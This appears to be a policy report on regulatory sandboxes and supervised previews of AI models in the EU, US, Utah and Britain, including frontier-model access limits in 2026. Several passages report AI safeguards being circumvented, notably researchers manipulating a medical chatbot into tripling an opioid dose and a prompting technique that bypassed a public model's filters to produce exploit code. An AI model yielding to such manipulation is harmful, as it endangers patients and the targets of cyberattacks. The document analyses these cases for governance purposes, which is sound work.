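The amendment that moved the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027 also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. One reason was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the necessary standards by then. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose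 models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. An official running a sandbox for a general-purpose product would therefore have little to measure it against.

On 4 December 2026, the EU's national governments agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, including those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. It asks governments to set entry criteria, settle who is liable, plan how a product will reach the market after testing, and be able to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm.

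The recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's September proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If national sandboxes repeatedly showed that the same rule got in the way, governments would have evidence for changing it. The recommendation cannot authorise a country to waive the AI Act, so a developer that wanted relief from the Act would still depend on Article 57.

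### Waivers from the White House

The United States has no general AI law that a federal sandbox could relax. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) notes that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for sandboxes run by individual agencies, such as the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would give the main role to the White House instead.

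A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and name the federal rules it wanted waived or modified. The office would pass the request to the agencies in charge of those rules, which would have 90 days to review it. An agency that did not answer in time would count as having no objection. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency.

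Suppose a company wants to sell, without the FDA's authorisation, software that adjusts patients' insulin doses. The FDA refuses to grant a waiver because the software has not been tested on children. The company appeals to the director, who could grant the waiver despite having no duty to approve medical devices and few staff who know how to. By contrast, in the British sandbox, the agency that waives a rule must also deal with the consequences.

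The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that the bill would let a White House office set aside protections that Congress had entrusted to expert agencies, and let companies choose which protections to escape. Cruz replied that people who build or use AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, and that courts already apply consumer, contract and negligence law to AI.

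Cruz is right that a waiver would not cancel those laws. But many federal protections are regulations, including the requirement to show that a device works before selling it, and the bill would let companies ask for relief from such rules. The critics' strongest objections are to the override and the rule on silence, and Congress could remove both and still create a sandbox.

The time limits are also loose. With renewals, a two-year waiver could last ten years, about twenty times as long as a typical FCA test. An AI company might replace its model a dozen times or more in that period, and the later versions could behave very differently from the one in the original application.

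The bill would do little for a research preview, because the developer would have to name a federal regulation that impeded the preview. It would mainly help a company that wanted to use a model in medicine, lending, aviation or another field with detailed federal rules. The pre-release review that the government ran for some models in 2026 is a separate arrangement.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

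In Utah, for example, a company can get a waiver for such a product by signing a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it can monitor those risks. The agreement sets limits on the test, such as how many people may use the product and where. It lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it once for up to another year.

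In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Normally only a licensed professional may do this. After a patient confirms that they are in Utah, the system looks up their current medications and asks the kinds of questions a doctor would ask. If the answers raise no concern, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy for about $4. Otherwise it passes the patient to a human doctor.

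The agreement limits which drugs the system can renew, as well as who can use it. The system can renew about 190 common medicines, but not painkillers that people might abuse, ADHD drugs, or injections. It cannot start a patient on a new drug. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI.

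The reviews give the state some evidence about common errors. If doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, the state can be 95% confident that the true rate in that class is below about 1.2% (3 divided by 250). That would still allow up to 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals, some of them harmless. A serious drug interaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would almost certainly not show up in the 250 reviews.

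Doctronic's own evidence was weaker for this purpose. The company reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. But urgent care is a different job from renewing a prescription that a doctor has already written, and the match rate doesn't measure how patients fared.

The pilot's list of drugs is a more reliable safeguard than the model's behaviour. In 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard reported that they had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a recommended dose of the opioid OxyContin. The pilot does not cover opioids, so someone who fooled the renewal system in the same way should still not have been able to get OxyContin. A developer could protect a general-purpose assistant in this way only by deciding in advance what it may do, which would make it much less general.

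The waiver covers only state law, so the FDA could still decide that the software is a medical device that needs its authorisation. The agreement works because it is clear which rule Utah relaxed, whom that rule protects and what safeguard replaces it. The developer of a general-purpose model could apply to the same office, but it would first have to find a Utah law that its preview would break.

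### Britain's AI Growth Lab

The British government proposed a broader scheme, the AI Growth Lab, in October 2025. The FCA and the MHRA can each relax only the rules within their own remit, so neither can relax all the rules for a product that several regulators oversee. A hospital robot that moves patients, records video and gives medical advice, for example, may face health, data and workplace rules. In the Growth Lab, the government could temporarily modify or suspend particular rules for a supervised test in any sector. It named health care, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing as possible places to start.

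Until early January 2026, the government took evidence on whether one central body or the individual regulators should run the scheme. The plan needed new legislation, because ministers cannot set aside most statutory rules on their own. The government said it would stop a test that broke its terms or created unacceptable risks, and that companies could be fined. It also proposed to protect some rules from change, including those on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers and intellectual property.

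Those exclusions address many of the criticisms of American waivers. They also leave very few rules that a developer of general-purpose models would want relaxed. Copyright is probably the rule these developers complain about most in Britain, and the government excluded it. The Growth Lab might help a company that wants to use a model to draft planning documents or inspect railway tracks, where old rules assume a person does the work.

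### Which rule a sandbox would relax

These laws touch on five kinds of rule that could matter to a preview.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What a sandbox can do |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to practise medicine, law or finance | Whoever offers that service | Replace the licence with other safeguards, as Utah did for renewals |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Mainly the maker of the finished product | Protect a firm from fines if it follows official guidance |
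| EU duties for general-purpose models | The model's developer | Possibly delay them, if a supervised test does not count as release |
| Data-protection law | Anyone who handles personal data | Allow some reuse of data for public-interest projects; rule out fines if the data authority took part |
| Liability for damage | Whoever the law holds responsible | Nothing, under the EU scheme |

Most of the rules that a sandbox can relax apply to those who use a model for a particular job. The rules for developers of general-purpose models mainly require them to test and document their models and report serious incidents. Waiving these requirements during a preview would deprive the regulator of the information that the test is supposed to produce. Europe's possible delay to the model duties has this problem, unless the sandbox plan requires the developer to meet them anyway.

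A developer might still join a sandbox for legal certainty. The Lyon start-up may not know whether its assistant becomes a high-risk system when a user asks it to sort job applications, and an official answer could save it from redesigning the product later. Regulators can give this guidance without waiving any rules. It is less useful to a large developer, which has its own lawyers and worries mainly about the Commission's enforcement of the model rules.

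A sandbox would be more useful if governments required approval before release. A developer could then get permission to run a small preview while the regulator decided on general release, much as Laka traded under a restricted licence before it had a full one. None of the laws described here creates that arrangement. The EU's law comes closest because it allows sandbox tests before the legal date of release, but a developer can avoid the supervision by releasing its model and complying with the ordinary duties.

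## Whether exposure to a general model can be limited

Laka's licence kept its test small, but an AI developer usually has to limit a preview by other means. It can choose the users, forbid some uses, cap each person's usage, filter requests and answers, keep logs and set an end date. Developers have tried most of these limits since 2022, and several have failed within days.

### ChatGPT's first weeks

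OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described it as a free research preview, meant to gather users' feedback and reveal the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

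Calling the release a preview did not limit who could use it. OpenAI could have closed registration at 100,000 users with little loss to its research, since a fault that affects one user in a thousand would affect about 100 of them, which is plenty to notice and study. The remaining users were worth far more to OpenAI as customers than as a source of evidence, so a developer has little reason to cap an open preview unless somebody requires it to.

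### Weights for approved researchers

When Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. Copies spread quickly, and some 4chan members said they were running the model on their own machines.

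Limiting a model's files to approved recipients fails if even one of them passes the files on. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 approved researchers, that chance is over 99% if each has a 1% chance of leaking the files, and about 39% if each has a 0.1% chance.

The research licence probably still deterred established companies from selling products built on the leaked weights, but it did very little to stop private users from using them to write spam.

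### Who got Mythos

Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private and sold access to the model. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

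Partners were to use the model for defensive work, mainly finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The company promised a public report within 90 days. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally and expected the project to last many months, but named no end date.

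Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, recounts a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders in a private chat group had been using the model since the first day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where Anthropic hosted the model from details of the company's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training data start-up. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

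David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told the magazine that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have breached the model already, but gave no evidence beyond the ease of the first breach.

Restricting access to about 50 organisations can still allow a lot of exposure, because it doesn't limit how many employees use the model or how much work they do with it. At the later price, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output. A sandbox plan for a model would need to count people and usage as well as firms.

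The list also grew quickly. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In October it moved the original members into a wider programme with three tiers of access, to which any qualifying security team can apply. The expansion may have been sensible, because more defenders could fix more flaws. But Anthropic could relax its limits itself because it had set them, whereas Laka had to ask the FCA to lift its restrictions.

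### Permitted uses and filters

Defenders and attackers are hard to tell apart by their requests alone, because both want to know whether a program has a flaw and how someone could exploit it. Anthropic expected its partners' tasks to include penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. The model can read the instruction and the code, but it usually cannot check whether the owner gave permission. A rule that allows only defensive use therefore depends heavily on who the users are.

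Filters are programs that inspect requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic uses them to sell one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas such as hacking and biology. The safeguards reduce performance only slightly on most work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, the version with safeguards scored 74.6% and the version without them scored 75.3%.

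The difficulty is greater in security work, where harmless and harmful requests look alike. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. It will stop 99 malicious requests and block about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests will be malicious. Loosening the filter would block fewer legitimate requests but let more attacks through.

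Developers get around this by combining the filter with an identity check. Anyone can use Fable, while a security team that passes Anthropic's vetting can use a model with fewer blocks. This works better than either limit alone because the public never gets the unfiltered model and the vetted users are few enough to monitor. But the public model still depends on its filter, and a determined user can keep rewording a request to get past it. In June 2026, a reported loophole in the filters was apparently enough for the US government to restrict Fable 5.

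### Caps on use and records of it

A rate cap limits how many requests an account can make in an hour or a day. It makes some kinds of misuse slow and expensive, such as scanning thousands of companies for weaknesses or collecting millions of answers to train a rival model. It works much better when the developer knows who its users are, because in an open preview one person can register many accounts.

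But a single answer can be enough to cause widespread damage. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it to the maintainers, who fixed it. An attacker who had found it first could have used that one result against every such machine, and a daily cap on requests would not have reduced the damage.

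A developer can use logs to spot a user who keeps rewording the same forbidden request and to work out later what an intruder did, though logs do not block anything. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for these purposes. Some of its customers are unwilling to leave records of their own security holes on another company's computers. Eligible security customers that already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data can retain it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data stored on the customer's side.

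These customers have passed vetting, so they are less likely than strangers to misuse the model. But they are also attractive targets for hackers, and if an intruder used one of their accounts, Anthropic would have fewer records of what happened. A regulator supervising a preview would want complete logs, and some of the most careful users would leave rather than accept them.

Someone also has to notice what the logs contain. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic said it was looking into a report, which suggests but does not prove that journalists found the intrusion before the company did.

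### Removing a skill before release

Moonshot, a Beijing company, planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so no limit on access could last. It tried instead to limit what the model could do. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised on. It removed both and kept the general coding work.

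The company then measured how the cuts affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released on 81%.

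That is a small reduction. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would need only four or five attempts to do what the other version did in three. This is a rough estimate, because real tasks vary and some may stay out of reach however often the model tries. The released model also did far better on the test than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

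In its defence, Moonshot says it did not want to extend what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7%, so an attacker gained little on this test from downloading Kimi instead. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders who maintain old code that seldom gets a security review. Both points are reasonable, but if every company compares its model with the best one already published, the capabilities of freely available models can keep rising in small steps that each look harmless.

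A limit inside the model has an advantage over a licence because it applies to people who ignore the rules. But it isn't permanent, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power could retrain the model on what Moonshot left out.

The best opportunity for supervision comes before a model's weights can be downloaded. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days, it could still change or withdraw the model. When it released Kimi K3 in July, the weights were due eleven days after the hosted version, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found in that assessment that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking tasks. But K3's safeguards did not block requests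 to develop attacks, The Decoder reports. Neither institute had the power to hold back the weights.

### How much time a limit buys

A developer that expects a dangerous ability to spread may limit access temporarily so that others can prepare. During the Mythos preview, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Attackers who later get a similarly capable model will not find those flaws in an updated copy.

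The length of the delay depends on how soon someone else publishes a comparable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a public closed model had matched a major open model's score on a combined index of tests and the day the open model's weights were released. Several leading open models were two to six months behind. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

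These figures measure general ability, and K3's poor results on hacking tasks suggest that the gap in a particular skill can be wider. Raschka counts from the day a closed model went on public sale, so a limited preview that begins earlier has more time before open models catch up. Even so, if a preview of a leading model followed the FCA's timetable of nine to sixteen months, open models would probably pass the model's general ability before the test ended, and the cap on users would no longer restrict access to that ability.

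### Harm to people outside the preview

The main objection to treating a limited preview like a sandbox test is that one user of a capable model can harm people who have never heard of the preview. The FCA's caps, by contrast, work because customers bear most of the losses. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that attackers could use a model like Mythos to freeze payment networks, shut down hospitals and take telephone and internet services offline. The developer can't calculate in advance the most it might owe a hospital's patients. An agent that acts outside its test environment can cause such harm without any outside user.

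A cap on users still makes a catastrophe less likely, but unlike the FCA's caps in finance, it doesn't make one any smaller. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A preview with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such user, and a preview with 100,000 would almost certainly include several. Vetting lowers the odds further. A regulator who approved a preview would have to accept a small chance of a very large loss, and the overall chance would grow with each additional preview.

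The need to limit exposure depends on what the model can do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's caution with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for disinformation and spam. Much stronger models followed, and society adjusted to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". A developer gains publicity by describing its product as too dangerous to release, so its stated fears alone are weak evidence that the product is dangerous.

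The evidence of what Mythos can do doesn't come only from its developer. Maintainers confirmed and fixed serious flaws that it found, and Mozilla's engineers repaired hundreds in a browser that millions of people use. GPT-2 had produced nothing comparable when OpenAI withheld it. The objection about third parties is therefore much stronger for a model that can break into computers than for a chatbot that invents facts. Most users of an ordinary chatbot preview mainly risk being misled themselves, which is closer to the risk in a fintech test. Many previews fall between these two cases.

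### Cutting off access

Defenders of supervised previews can answer that a hosted model is unusually easy to control after release. Its developer can narrow or stop access for everyone at once. A drug company, by contrast, can recall pills from pharmacies but not those patients have swallowed, and an insurer normally can't cancel every policy overnight when it finds a mistake in the wording. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 after a US government order and later restored it for a set of American organisations.

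This is a good reply for hosted access, and it gives a regulator something that financial supervisors rarely have. It does not apply to models with public weights, such as LLaMA and Kimi, or to any model whose weights have been stolen.

Cutting off a user also doesn't take back what the user already has. Someone who obtained working attack code on Monday can run it on Friday without the model. A cutoff can prevent only the harm that would have come from using the model after the developer noticed, so how quickly the developer notices matters at least as much as how quickly it can cut off access. If an intruder can extract one usable flaw a day, the intruder will have one flaw if found after a day and fourteen if found after two weeks.

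Switching off a preview also disrupts honest users' work. A bank that is halfway through repairing its systems may need the model to check the repairs, and the more useful a preview becomes, the more reluctant its developer will be to interrupt it. A supervisor could ask the developer for an early-closure plan like the ones the FCA requires. It could also ask for a trial in which a team posing as intruders gets into the preview and the developer has to find them and shut them out within a fixed time.

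## How the US government supervised model previews in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government ran the closest thing yet to a sandbox for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials limited who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, tested the models, and then let the companies release them widely. They acted partly by request and partly by legal order, and improvised much of the procedure.

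### The June order

Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos in April worried officials because hackers could turn such a model against critical computer networks. The White House spent weeks arguing over how strict its response should be. President Trump pulled one version of an executive order amid concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. According to press reports cited in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the administration originally planned to let the government have a model 90 days before anyone else, and cutting that to 30 days did much to calm the industry.

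Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask officials whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for AI models.

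The 30 days come before trusted partners get a model, and the public may get it much later. If a developer handed over a model on 1 September, its partners could start using it on 1 October, but the order sets no date for anyone else. Just Security points out that a developer and the government could keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the American lead in AI. The order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities could get access to covered models. The aim, as with Anthropic's April preview, was to give defenders a head start.

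Several critics of the order accept the principle of security review before release. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, calls it reasonable in principle because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she objects to how officials carried it out.

### Ten days after the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were two forms of one model. Fable 5 was filtered for the public, and Mythos 5 was reserved for a small number of security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

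Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around its filters. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

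Anthropic sets its filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, which gives it a margin for error. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique bypassed the filters only within this margin, for routine defensive work. The worst kind of bypass, a "universal jailbreak", would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but an outside expert agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes him saying that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed there was "any factual basis for this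 action". Stamos works for an AI security company, but that gives him no clear reason to defend Anthropic.

Officials could answer that on 12 June they had a report of a failed safeguard and no comparison with older models. A filter that had failed within three days of launch might well have had other flaws. That would justify a short pause to run the comparison, but it does not explain why the government chose a ban on foreigners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's later explanation was vague. He said the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

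The legal basis was also doubtful. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not enough to count as an export. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

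The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after being unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

For five days, some customers could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the safer one. Officials may have trusted vetted cyber defenders more than they trusted any filter. That is a sensible reason for a limited preview, though it suggests that they cared more about who used the model than about the flaw Amazon had found.

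### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. One of the offices was the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would put in charge of waivers.

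The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI proposed customers and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI assessed the model as below "Critical", the company's highest category of hacking risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most capable version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

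OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company also wanted to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. When a filter flagged an answer that the model was still writing, the system could pause while a larger model read the conversation and decided whether to withhold the answer. A group of 20 customers is large enough to reveal common problems. If the safeguards seriously hindered one organisation in ten, the group would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If they hindered one in a hundred, the chance would be only 18%.

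The preview could show much less about deliberate misuse, because the government had approved customers who were unlikely to attempt it. The MHRA's test of the note-taking tool TORTUS had the same limitation. Evidence on misuse had to come from deliberate attacks on GPT-5.6. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks and hired outside experts to attempt others. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

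On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT 5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how to release their models.

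OpenAI had cooperated reluctantly. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted a short preview as the quickest way to a wide release. A two-week delay probably did most customers little harm. But if companies can't predict how long a delay will last, their customers can't plan around it, and cyber defenders who are left off the access list don't benefit from the head start.

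### An unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed some companies on 4 August but did not publish the text. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so the summer's previews are a reasonable guide to its contents.

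Most public information about the review comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would limit which employees could use the model, store it in a high-security environment, and keep detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several agencies would take part, and no single office would be in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

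These precautions make sense, given that outsiders had got into the Mythos preview through a contractor's systems. They protect the model from theft, but they don't show outsiders how officials test it or what result would worry those officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. Because the government asks for nearly finished models, officials would examine something very close to what users will get, but the developer would have less time to fix a serious fault.

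The White House had not published the text of the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the text, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

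By then the companies were separating public and restricted access themselves. Qiaeru's personal blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had chosen. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

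OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Astra came out exactly 30 days after the August briefing, which left time for a full government review, but the date alone doesn't show that one took place, and nobody was required to announce a review.

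### Measured against the five parts of a sandbox

The entry test was the easiest part to improve. An FCA applicant can read five published criteria, while an AI developer had to guess whether officials would count its model as covered. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) quotes a source who summed up the definition as the government telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one. A developer could ask officials, but only by telling them about an unreleased product.

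De Mooy suggests publishing a simple screen and keeping the detailed tests classified. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with public limits on key length and secret assessment methods. The framework also leaves out open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. According to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not care about.

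No agreed testing plan for Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 has become public. OpenAI had its own questions about GPT-5.6, but nobody has published what the government hoped to learn or what result would count against the model. Anthropic made its commitments only after it had withdrawn its models. It promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research.

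The FCA also makes firms plan for an early closure. Fable 5's users had no such protection. De Mooy notes that every organisation relying on the model learned without warning that a government decision could cut off their access to a critical supplier. A hospital or bank that had built a service on it would have needed a substitute the same day.

Scope limits were the strongest part of the supervision, at least for GPT-5.6. The model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, the government knew who the customers were, and OpenAI could not easily add more without consulting officials. Anthropic, by contrast, had widened its April preview on its own. But the published limits for both previews counted organisations, not the people using the models. The limit on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 failed because officials based it on nationality, which Anthropic did not record and could not check in time. By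 early August, according to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations were approved for access, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

Supervision was technically serious but hard for outsiders to see. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. But the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while it implemented the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The framework also has no public standard for reporting incidents, so developers have no common rule on what to report, or when, if a model causes harm after its review.

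No single official could give a developer a final answer, whereas an FCA case officer helps a firm get one. Before GPT-5.6 came out, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. De Mooy proposes, at a minimum, publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Such figures would reveal nothing about a model's abilities, and the EU already requires annual reports on its AI sandboxes.

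The rules for ending a preview were the weakest part of the supervision. The order allows "up to 30 days", but De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 preview left open when that period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. No standard for passing was public. A new filter seems to have satisfied officials in Fable 5's case, though they might have accepted the same release sooner if they had first agreed how serious Amazon's finding was.

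Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily someone could find it. According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because older models could do the same work. A shared scale might have spared Fable 5's users much of the 19 days, if someone other than the developer had done the scoring.

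### The "de facto licensing" argument

Critics of very different politics have concluded that the US government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, predicted in early June that the voluntary scheme would be involuntary in practice, and later that month he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that this had happened. His main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements. He thought even the administration did not know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos.

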